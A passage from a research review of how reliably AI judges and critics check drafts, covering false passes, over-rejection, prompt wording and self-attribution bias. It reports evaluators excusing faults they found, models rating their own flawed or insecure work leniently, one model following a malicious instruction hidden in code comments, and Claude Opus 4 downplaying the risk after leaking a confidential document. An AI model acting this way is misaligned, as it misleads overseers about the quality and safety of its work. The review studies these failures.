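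Some invalid items got past all 14 judges. Jain and colleagues put the share at 26% in one place and 29% in another. If each judge had independently missed three-quarters of the invalid items, only about 2% would have got past them all. The researchers also tested combining the judges, but these shared misses limit how much that can help. The difficulty may lie in the task, because a judge has to work out what the student intended, what the program does instead and whether the suggested change would help. Feedback can diagnose a problem correctly and still recommend a fix that doesn't work.

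### Planted errors in economics papers

Recent results from economics look far better. Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies, too many for people to review at reasonable cost. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can check such papers. It is based on a catalogue of research errors, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED). The main test gives a critic papers that each contain one planted error and measures recall, the share of those errors it finds.

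The first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, detected about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models detected five in six. In July 2026, about 18 months after the benchmark's starting point, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99%. The lowest cost of detecting half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold within a year.

If a gate failed every paper in which the critic found the planted error, 99% recall would mean an *F* of about 1%. That would be low enough for a reliable pass even at a base rate of 10%, provided that the critic also passes nearly all clean papers, which recall doesn't measure. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they selected it.

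A critic can achieve high recall by objecting to everything. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests models on financial statements, some with planted errors. In seven of 14 complete runs with a guided checklist, the model reported an error in every statement, so it had 100% recall but passed none of the clean statements. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, detected every category of observable error and passed all the clean statements. The sample used unrounded figures, which probably made discrepancies easier to spot than in a published account.

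CRED's critics had lower recall when a paper contained more than one error. The lower recall affects repair more than the gate's verdict, because one detected error is enough to fail a draft but a reviser needs to know about all of them. Suppose a paper has five errors and a critic finds each independently with a probability of five in six. It would almost never miss all five, but it would find all five only 40% of the time. With a recall of 99% per error, it would find them all 95% of the time. Both estimates are too high if extra errors reduce the critic's recall.

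The confidence scores on CRED were too poorly calibrated to be used to decide which papers could safely skip human review. Sending only the doubtful cases to a person requires calibrated confidence, which means, for example, that about nine in ten of the findings a model gives 90% confidence are correct.

### How far planted errors stand for natural ones

Researchers plant errors so that they know which ones the critic should find. To measure recall on natural errors, someone first has to find those errors another way, and the calculation omits any that nobody finds.

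Planted errors may also be easier to detect than real ones. Someone who changes a number in a table may leave the old number in the text, so the critic only has to notice the conflict. But an author who misunderstands a variable may define, analyse and interpret it in the same mistaken way throughout, leaving no contradiction. This is a plausible reason to discount results like CRED's, but not a basis for deciding by how much.

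In a suitable task, critics can find many of the errors that models make. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) tested two ways of checking models' translations of word problems into mathematical optimisation problems, which have variables, constraints and an objective. The tests used mistakes that models had really made. A check of the problem's structure found 83% of errors in variables and 67% of errors in constraints, while a check based on the solution found 95% and 79%. Both methods were worse at finding errors in constraints, missing a fifth to a third of them.

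An experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and others had a less favourable result with earlier models. Teams tried to reproduce published social-science findings and find errors in the work. Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted or AI-led teams, and AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than AI-led ones. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the experiment suggests how much a critic can miss when nobody has planted the errors.

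The Singapore and Zurich studies differ in their models, tasks and prompts as well as in the origin of the errors, so comparing them can't settle the question. The Zurich critics have since scanned all 1,000 generated papers. Experts could check the critics' reports to learn how many of the reported faults are real. To learn how many natural errors the critics missed, they would have to examine papers that the critics passed.

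### Correct work that critics reject

Jin and Chen's study of code review found the opposite fault to the one in the Singapore study. They tested three prompts on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The shortest prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the full prompt asked for an explanation and a corrected program wherever the verdict was no. The table gives the HumanEval results, with the true-pass rate before the false-pass rate.

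| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% / 2% | 41% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% / 2% | 66% / 1% | 64% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74% / 9% | 77% / 7% | 66% / 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 64% / 7% | 69% / 15% | 51% / 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% / 17% | 13% / 7% | 16% / 6% |

GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and 120 when it also had to explain and repair, but the number of buggy programs it passed fell from four to none. On the larger MBPP set, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451, or 88% of the correct programs. The effect was smaller for Claude and Gemini. Asking Mistral for an explanation without a repair made it more lenient.

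A pass from such a strict judge is strong evidence that a draft is correct. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o's *T*/*F* on HumanEval was about 30, similar to AceMath-7B-RM's. A fail is much weaker evidence of an error. If 900 of 1,000 drafts were correct, GPT-4o with the full prompt would reject about 659 good programs to stop 100 bad ones. A pipeline with a revision step would send each of those good programs back for an unnecessary change.

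Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. Nearly half (48%) were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14% were based on an invented requirement, 13% on a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as stopping a loop one step early, and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some rejections may be defensible, since a short description can allow more than one reading and the researchers treated the reference program as correct. But this can't explain GPT-4o's increase from 43 rejections to 120, because the programs and descriptions were the same under each prompt.

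The verdict and the explanation sometimes contradicted each other. GPT-4o, which was also the evaluator for this part of the study, found 61 contradictions in its own reviews and 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the verdict rejected the program while the explanation supported it. In 88% of Gemini's, the verdict passed the program while the explanation described a defect. The full prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have helped the model reach the verdict. A gate that uses only the verdict may therefore pass or reject a program contrary to the critic's own explanation.

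Over-rejection also appears outside programming. *PROBE* (2026) examined whether agents follow the policies that govern their work. Two researchers labelled 208 cases and agreed on 207, of which 42 contained violations. A model judge caught 90% of the violations, but only 24% of its flags were correct, compared with the 20% expected from flagging cases at random. These rates imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 120 of the 165 cases without a violation. None of its flags was correct on the one policy in the comparison that the researchers rated critical.

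### A critic that corrected a labelling system

A critic with a narrower task did much better. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects. The labels recorded the arguments people used to assess a project, such as the health of its community or the involvement of its mentors. For each of six labels, a researcher checked 60 emails that GPT-4o had given that label. The share labelled wrongly ranged from 8% to 53% across the six labels.

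The researcher found two kinds of mistake. Sometimes GPT-4o misapplied the definition, for instance by recording mentor involvement because the writer was a mentor. In other emails, people were debating whether a criterion should count, and GPT-4o mistook this for a judgement about the project. The team wrote a critic prompt that described both mistakes and used it for the four labels with the most errors. A fresh GPT-4o call received the email, the label's definition and the original justification, and decided whether the label should stand.

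The critic caught between 58% and 84% of the wrong labels, depending on the label. The published rates imply that it rejected about 67 of the 88 wrong labels in the audited sample and about 12 of the 152 right ones. It therefore passed about 92% of the right labels (*T*) and about 24% of the wrong ones (*F*). The share of correct labels rose from 63% before the check to 87% among those that passed.

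Performance on the whole task also improved. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor involvement and from 0.52 to 0.69 for technical and market significance. It rose by only 0.04 and 0.05 for the other two labels. The critic examined only emails that already had a label, so it could not restore labels that the first call had missed.

An email could support a label for several reasons, and early versions of the critic tended to report an error when just one of them failed. Dunivin and colleagues added a rule that is relevant to any critic that looks for faults: keep the label if any reason holds. They repeated the instruction in capitals, but the critic still sometimes rejected valid labels. The measured rates may make the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers used the same audited emails to identify the mistakes and to test the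 critic.

### What accounts for the spread

The Singapore, code-review and email studies all used GPT-4o as a judge. It is an old model, and the studies may have used different versions of it, but comparing them gives some idea of how much results vary when the model stays roughly the same.

| What GPT-4o judged | Origin of the errors | *T* | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on student programs | Made naturally by models | Over 96% for most judges | At least 46%, and over 75% for most judges |
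| Labels on emails | Made naturally by GPT-4o | About 92% | About 24% |
| HumanEval programs, verdict only | Planted | 74% | 2% |
| HumanEval programs, with explanation and fix | Planted | 27% | 0% |

Only the prompt changed between the last two rows, so its wording accounts for the difference. When asked for faults and repairs, GPT-4o rejected far more correct work. The wording can't explain why the judge was so much more lenient in Singapore, because even the neutral one-word question about HumanEval produced an *F* of only 2%. The task and the type of error are likelier explanations. A critic can check a short function against a stated requirement by tracing it, but to judge feedback it must also predict whether someone else's advice will work. The email critic's task required difficult interpretation, but its prompt named the mistakes to look for.

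*Checking the Checkers*, a broader survey of 58 studies of verifiers used in training, supports this explanation. It finds that what a verifier checks and who built it determine whether it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects. A single ranking of judges from lenient to strict would therefore be misleading.

The model's generation can still make a large difference, as CRED shows on a fixed type of task. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models that check citations on 2,526 bibliography entries covering 14 kinds of fabrication. False-alarm rates differed about tenfold between models, and neither smaller models nor better prompts could match the leading models' balance of errors. Letting a model look up references helped it catch more fabrications but also led to more false alarms. General popularity is a less useful guide, since Jain and colleagues found that models ranked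 highly in human preference votes could still be poor at catching invalid feedback.

The quality of the drafting model also affects *F*. The phone-agent study found that weaker agents made blunter mistakes, which were easier to detect. The survey of verifiers likewise reports that a verifier's errors shift as the model in training improves. A better drafting model can therefore raise the base rate but make the remaining mistakes harder for the judge to catch. The invented judge from earlier had *T* at 90% and *F* at 40%. Suppose a new drafting model raises the base rate from 70% to 90%, but its subtler errors raise *F* to 70%. The precision of a pass would rise from 84% to 92%, but the judge would add only 2 points to the base rate, down from 14.

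## How a list of faults becomes a pass or a fail

A draft can pass even after a critic finds a real fault in it. Someone or something has to decide how serious each fault is and where to set the threshold for failing, so two judges with the same list of faults can reach opposite verdicts.

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic published an account of a system in which one model builds software and another evaluates it. In one case, the evaluator praised the design, built-in AI agent and server code of a browser-based music-production program. It also found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, although the specification called for both. Suppose a judge turned that critique into marks out of ten, with 9 for visual design, 8 for code quality, 7 for functionality and 4 for product depth. The program would pass a gate that requires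 an average of 7, but fail one that requires at least 6 on every criterion.

A judge can also note a fault and give it almost no weight. *BadScientist* (2025) found that AI reviewers often raised concerns about a research paper's integrity and still scored the paper highly enough to accept it. OpenAI's o3 did this in 26% to 52% of the cases where it raised such a concern. A pipeline that uses only the score would accept those papers.

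### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

The Anthropic engineer wanted Claude, the company's model, to build complete applications without human help. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then wrote the software one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator agreed in writing on what finished work would look like. For the level editor in a program for making video games, that agreement listed 27 criteria. After each sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and graded it.

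Using a separate agent as the evaluator did not make the evaluation strict. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs that appeared only in unusual cases. Better testing would have caught more of those bugs, but it wouldn't have stopped the evaluator from approving work when it had already found enough evidence to fail it.

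The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts a person would have decided differently, and rewrote the prompt to correct them. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable. The evaluator also applied a hard threshold to each of four criteria: product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received details of the problem. Under this rule an attractive interface can't make up for a broken feature. But the evaluator still sets the scores, so it can still understate a fault by scoring too generously.

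To test the system, the engineer asked it and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to build a 2D game maker. The single agent's game did not respond to the player's input. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. Its evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tried.

When Anthropic released the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and ran the evaluator only at the end. On tasks the new model could do reliably by itself, the evaluator was now an unnecessary expense. The precision formula predicts this, because a judge can add little when nearly every draft is correct. The evaluator was still useful on harder work, such as the music program, which took about four hours and $124 to build. In a second round of checks, it found that the program's record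 button switched on and off without recording anything.

This is an engineer's report rather than a controlled experiment. The three-agent system also had a planner, written agreements and far more computation than the single agent, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The engineer tuned the evaluator to match one person's judgement, and that person also assessed the results. The report is good evidence that a judge can excuse faults it has found, but it gives no figure for how often this happens.

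### What judges do before a wrong verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more systematically at how judges reach their verdicts. A stronger model answered up to 976 programming problems or 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and a weaker model judged each answer. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule linking the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. Depending on the condition, the judge saw the answer alone, the answer with the stronger model's arguments for it, or the answer with those arguments and a critic's assessment.

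Claude Opus then classified the judges' written reasoning for all the puzzle verdicts and a sample of the programming verdicts. No human checked its labels, so large differences between judges are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

In 89% to 100% of false passes on the puzzles, the judge accepted the drafter's rule and checked the answer against it instead of testing the rule against the puzzle. In one case, the drafter claimed that the output was four copies of the input, two of them flipped. The judge confirmed that several rows fitted this description and passed the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. One of the puzzle's worked examples contradicted the rule, but the judge never tried the rule on it.

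Programming verdicts varied more with the judge. For two small judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, 92% to 100% of false passes came from shortcuts, such as repeating the drafter's claims and treating that as a check. The larger Qwen3.5-35B accepted the drafter's framing in 9% to 51% of its false passes, depending on what it had seen. In 35% to 70% of false passes across the three judges, the judge ran only the test cases that the drafter or critic had supplied.

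False fails had a different cause. In 67% to 100% of them, the judge had built its own argument against a correct answer, often from a slightly mistaken version of the puzzle's rule. In one programming case, Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program on the grounds that it would overwrite the last item in a list whenever an index was −1, but the line just above the disputed one prevented this. The program passed all ten of its tests, and the critic had endorsed it.

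Even an accurate critique may not change the verdict. One program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1, and the critic identified this failure. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table in which the program handled zero separately and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge passed it and reported 99% confidence.

That judge also checked less when it had a critic. Without one, 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts were based on its own checking, compared with 16% to 31% with one. It seems to have treated the critic as another opinion to summarise. The critic helped in three of the five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. Adding the critic to the drafter's arguments reduced false passes by 7 to 10 per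 100 answers.

The critiques that helped gave the judge something specific to test. One program had to build a tree (a branching structure in which each point has a size) whose sizes added up to a requested total. Without a critic, the judge re-ran the sample inputs and a trivial case, ticked off a list of safety properties and passed the program. When a critic pointed out that the program's minimum total was too low, the judge worked out that the sizes in a three-point tree must add up to at least 5 and that the program would accept a smaller total.

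### Whether the draft's reasoning informs or persuades

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares judges' assessments of the same answers with and without the drafter's reasoning. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% of them right. The table converts the published results, which are shares of all answers, into true-pass and false-pass rates. Each cell gives the rate for the answer alone, then the rate for the answer with its reasoning.

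| Judge | *T* | *F* | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 34% → 25% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 47% → 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 38% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 49% → 69% |

The reasoning persuaded the weakest judge and made the two strongest more sceptical. Claude's passes became much more reliable, but Claude also rejected nearly half of the right answers. In one case, the drafter was asked when Toyota first came to the United States. In its reasoning, it mentioned that some sources gave 1957 for the first imports, but it settled on 1958, which was wrong. A judge that saw only "1958" would not have known about the conflicting date.

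On grade-school mathematics, showing the reasoning to Qwen3-8B, the judge, raised its agreement with the correct labels from 75% to 95%, but also raised the share of wrong answers it passed from 40% to 87%. Agreement was high because 94% of the answers were right and the judge now passed 99% of all answers.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, even the strong ones, became more likely to pass wrong answers. Tu and colleagues also edited the reasoning to see what the judges were responding to. Inserting true but irrelevant facts made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and inserting false facts strengthened the effect. So the judges were responding both to accuracy and to how smoothly the text read.

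For comparison, the debate study used newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 119 puzzle answers by Claude Opus 4.6, of which 72 were correct. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the judge saw | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47 of 72 | 19 of 47 | 71% |
| Answer and drafter's arguments | 69 of 72 | 33 of 47 | 68% |
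| Answer, drafter's arguments and critic's arguments | 71 of 72 | 22 of 47 | 76% |

The drafter's arguments helped the judge recognise correct answers it had been unable to confirm alone, and its overall accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. But they also led the judge to pass 14 more wrong answers, so a pass became slightly less reliable. Adding a critic undid most of that harm and kept the benefit.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter when it saw the drafter's reasoning, whereas Opus 4.5 became more lenient when it saw the drafter's arguments. This may be because Sonnet saw the working that led to the answer, including any doubts, while Opus saw a case written to convince a judge. The tasks and models also differed, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, that would be a reason to give a judge the drafter's working without a closing defence of the answer.

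### Scores, severity classes and separate criteria

A score keeps more information than a pass or fail, but its meaning depends on the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models to rate the tone and toxicity of sentences and compared their ratings with human volunteers'. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point range. Scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 produced smaller errors (0.44 points per sentence) than scales of 1 to 7 and −3 to 3 (0.55 points). The distortion was worst when judges rated toxicity on the −3 to 3 scale, perhaps because they took zero to mean neutral. Converting a cut-off proportionally from one scale to another could therefore make the gate stricter or looser.

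Small differences in score may also mean little. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models rated papers that a conference had accepted higher than those it had rejected, but none reproduced the human reviewers' distinction between accepted papers chosen for posters and those chosen for talks. Conferences choose talks partly for reasons other than quality, so this is weak evidence about a model's ability to recognise excellent work. Neither study compared a score with a direct pass or fail on the same drafts, so which format works better for a correctness gate remains an open question.

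The order of verdict and reasons can matter. As described earlier, GPT-4 passed fewer wrong mathematics answers when it reasoned before giving its verdict. In the code reviews that Jin and Chen studied, the verdict always came first, so GPT-4o became stricter merely because the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair afterwards. Reasoning first does not guarantee a better verdict, since Anthropic's evaluator reasoned itself into approval and Qwen3.5-35B reasoned itself into finding a bug that did not exist.

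Severity classes make the weighing explicit, but a model can assign them badly. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compared the concerns raised by four AI review systems with those of the official reviewers on 48 machine-learning papers, half of them accepted. Most configurations marked 25% to 55% of their concerns about accepted papers as decisive, although the conferences had treated none of the official concerns about those papers as a reason to reject. These shares are approximate because a model had to infer the severity labels for most of the reviews.

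One of the systems found 44% of the official concerns about rejected papers, the joint highest figure among the systems that ran on Claude Opus. A developer who measured only how many faults it found would have rated it highly, but it accepted only 8% of the papers that had actually been accepted. Most of the other systems wrote reviews without a verdict, so a reader had to infer one from the text. The apparent effect of changing the underlying model then ranged from 46 to 96 percentage points, depending on who read the reviews and which rules they applied.

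If a draft must meet a hard threshold on every criterion, its strengths can't cancel out its weaknesses, but each extra criterion adds another chance of rejecting sound work. Suppose a judge applies four criteria and wrongly fails sound work on each of them 5% of the time, independently. A sound draft then passes 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If a draft has one fault, and the judge misses it 30% of the time on the relevant criterion, the draft passes 26% of the time (0.3 × 0.95³).

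The factor *T*/*F* is 3.2, the same as the relevant criterion would give by itself (0.95 / 0.3). The other three criteria reject more drafts without making a pass stronger evidence that this fault is absent, so they are useful only for the other faults they might catch. With 27 criteria, as in the level-editor agreement, a false-fail rate of 2% on each would reduce *T* to 58%.

### How a stricter prompt trades one error for another

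A developer who finds a judge too lenient will usually tell it to be stricter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured the effect of this instruction on ten reasoning models, most of them released in 2026. The models judged 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very difficult questions, with the correct answers available for comparison. Their judgements were right 96.5% of the time on average, and a longer, more detailed prompt barely changed that.

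The prompt mainly affected the kind of error the judge made. False passes made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, which added instructions, examples and a step-by-step procedure. At the average accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. That would mean roughly 17 false passes and 4 false fails with the short prompt, and roughly 11 false passes and 10 false fails with the long one. The detailed prompt hardly reduced the number of errors, but it would suit a pipeline in which a false pass does more harm than a false fail.

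Setting the judge models to reason less had no measurable effect on their accuracy or strictness. But the judges had the correct answers, so they had little to work out. The result may not apply to a judge that has to solve the problem itself. Some of the labels also came from agreement among the judges, which could hide mistakes they all made.

The trade-off between catching errors and rejecting correct work is much less even when the judge has no reference answer. When Jin and Chen added the request for an explanation and a fix to the prompt for the MBPP problems, GPT-4o rejected about 14 more correct programs for each extra bug it caught. A pipeline with that prompt would release about one in eight correct drafts. On QuixBugs, a set of 40 short algorithms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught one more bug with the fuller prompt and rejected only four more correct programs.

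Strict instructions can also make verdicts worse. In the debate study, the judge's instructions were to work through an example, treat the drafter's defence as biased, find a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards a pass when in doubt. Removing these instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.75 on programs it saw without a critic. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the demand for a failing input had led the model to invent one, as it did with the list index.

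The same change made almost no difference to the larger Qwen3.5-122B and reduced gpt-oss-20B's score from 0.79 to 0.72. Part of that fall may have come from badly formatted replies, which became more common without the longer instructions.

The judge model can affect strictness even more than the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff looked separately at 124 answers on which at least 90% of the judge designs, but not all, agreed. On these, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false fail and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass. Gemini may have favoured answers from another Google model. Replacing the judge model can therefore make a strict gate lenient even if the prompt stays the same.

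## When the judge is the model that wrote the draft

Many pipelines use one model for every call, so the model that wrote the draft also judges it. Self-verification is convenient and sometimes works well. GPT-4o, for example, rejected about three-quarters of its own wrong email labels after researchers described its usual mistakes in the prompt. But a model can also be lenient towards its own drafts, for two separate reasons.

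Suppose a draft adds 17 and 26 to get 33, and dates a treaty to 1961 instead of 1963. The model can add, so it would probably flag the wrong sum in someone else's draft. If it passes the sum in its own draft, the likely cause is self-attribution, meaning it treats the draft as something it has already said and judges it more leniently. But if the model learned the wrong year in training, it will pass the date in anyone's draft, because the judging call lacks the correct year, as the drafting call did.

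Presenting the draft as supplied text in a fresh context can remove self-attribution, but if the judge doesn't know the treaty's real date, correcting it requires a different model or an external check. The benefit of starting a new conversation therefore depends on which kind of mistake the drafts contain.

### The same mistake in two positions

To isolate self-attribution, a researcher has to show that the model could have corrected the mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did this by putting identical mistakes in two positions. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer. In the other, the user's message contained only the question, and the wrong answer was placed at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had just written it, for the model to continue. The only difference was whether the conversation's formatting marked the wrong answer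 as the user's or the model's.

Tsui illustrates the method with the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. When the claim was in the user's message, the model replied that the answer was 2 and explained how addition works, but when the claim was in its own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

The full test had 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 grade-school word problems and 448 harder mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 wrote the mistakes for the word problems, while the harder problems used mistakes that models had actually made. Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without long preliminary working. The table shows how often, on average, their final answers were right.

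| Position of the mistake | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Model's own reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two rows the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the user's message}}$$

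A blind spot of 0% means the model corrects mistakes equally often in the user's message and in its own reply, and 100% means it never recovers from a mistake in its own reply. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%. Two commercial Anthropic models also had blind spots, of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 corrected nearly every mistake in the user's message but only 43% of those in its own reply.

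For the last row of the table, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake and let the model continue. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3% with no new information or further training, so the models already had the ability to correct most of these mistakes. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

The training data may explain this. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in collections of example answers that developers use to train chat models. In most of the conventional collections, at least three-quarters of the answers contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median answer contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. People who write example answers usually remove their false starts before submitting them, so a model trained on these answers gets few examples of someone correcting a mistake.

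To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 answers from one of the reasoning collections, and the model's blind spot fell by 76.0%. Part of the fall comes from the formula, because the retrained model also corrected fewer mistakes in the user's message (56% on the word problems, down from 65%). Most of it reflects real improvement, since the model corrected 36% of the mistakes in its own reply, up from 2%.

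Tsui also intervened inside the model. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and these differ on average between the two positions. Subtracting that average difference while Llama processed a mistake in its own reply raised its success on the word problems from 2% to 26%. A random change of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the position itself holds back correction, although Tsui ran this experiment on only two small models.

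The blind spot is not a false-pass rate, because nobody asked these models to review anything and they had to interrupt their own reply to correct it. A critic is prompted to find faults, which may have some of the same effect that "Wait" had here. The models also had to produce the right answer, whereas a judge only has to reject the wrong one.

### Rating code after writing it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested a setup closer to a judge. They asked models to write patches (small changes to existing code) for reported problems in real software, then had the same model rate each patch for correctness from 0 to 10. The model gave its rating in the same reply as the patch, in its next turn, or in a fresh context where the patch appeared in the user's message. They used the software's own tests to determine which patches worked. Across this and several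 other tasks, the study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ratings do no better than chance. AUROC is calculated from the ratings themselves, so it doesn't depend on where the cut-off between pass and fail is set.

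For patches by GPT-5, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. These differences can greatly affect how well a gate works. The last two columns below are estimates that assume the ratings of working and broken patches follow bell curves of equal width, the developer sets the cut-off to pass 90% of working patches, and half of all patches work.

| Where GPT-5 rated its own patch | AUROC | Estimated *F* | Estimated precision of a pass |
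|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 2% | 98% |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 24% | 79% |
| Same reply | 0.89 | 33% | 73% |

GPT-5 was worse at telling its working patches from its broken ones in the conversation where it had written them, because its ratings of the broken patches rose more than its ratings of the working ones. A developer can't fix this simply by raising the cut-off, because that would also reject more of the working patches.

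Khullar and colleagues ruled out differences in wording between the formats as the explanation. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches in the same formats, with each patch placed where Claude's own work would normally appear, and AUROC stayed at 0.99. In this test, the bias arose only when the judge had written the patch. A developer who tests a judge on stored patches by other models would therefore miss the bias, and the verdicts would get worse once the judge started rating its own work.

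Tsui's models, by contrast, left mistakes uncorrected when these appeared in their own reply, even though GPT-4.1 had written the mistakes. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so the difference in results could have several explanations. One possibility is that asking a model for a rating is enough to make it scrutinise text that only looks like its own, but not text it actually wrote.

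Telling the judge who wrote a patch made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context, described as the judge's own work, as another model's work, or without naming an author. Each model's average ratings typically varied by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale across these descriptions. Removing "you wrote this" from a judge's prompt is therefore unlikely to help much if the draft stays in the conversation that produced it.

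Some of the shifts were large enough to reverse a decision. One model, which had written an insecure patch after following a malicious instruction hidden in code comments, was five times as likely to approve the patch when it judged it as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 after it had sent the document. Shifts of this size in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before rating insecure code had no consistent effect.

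Not every model showed the bias on every task. The tasks were also short, so the results may not carry over to an agent that has worked for hours and kept only a summary of its earlier steps.

### Reviews in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in old and new sessions using Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model than those in the patch study. Claude wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each piece, 150 in all. Claude reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. Precision here refers to the errors Claude reported, not to passes.

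| Review | Text the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The piece | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the piece | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, two reviews | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

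The fresh session did only slightly better than a single review in the same session. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). The fresh session did reliably beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). This supports using a new session for a second review, but the experiment doesn't show that a new session is better for the first.

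Song's first version claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. The revised version withdrew most of that claim because the advantage over two of them came from the first run. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because its records could not be confirmed as unedited model output. All three comparisons would still have been statistically significant with that run included, so the revised conclusion depends on excluding it.

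The advantage may have been so small for several reasons. The mistakes were planted rather than made by the judge, and in the patch study the bias mostly affected text that the judge had produced itself. The same-session reviews were also in Korean and the fresh ones in English. The program that matched reports to planted errors compared them with Korean descriptions, so it may have undercounted the errors that the English reviews found. It may also have missed valid reports in general, which would help explain why recall was below 30% under every condition.

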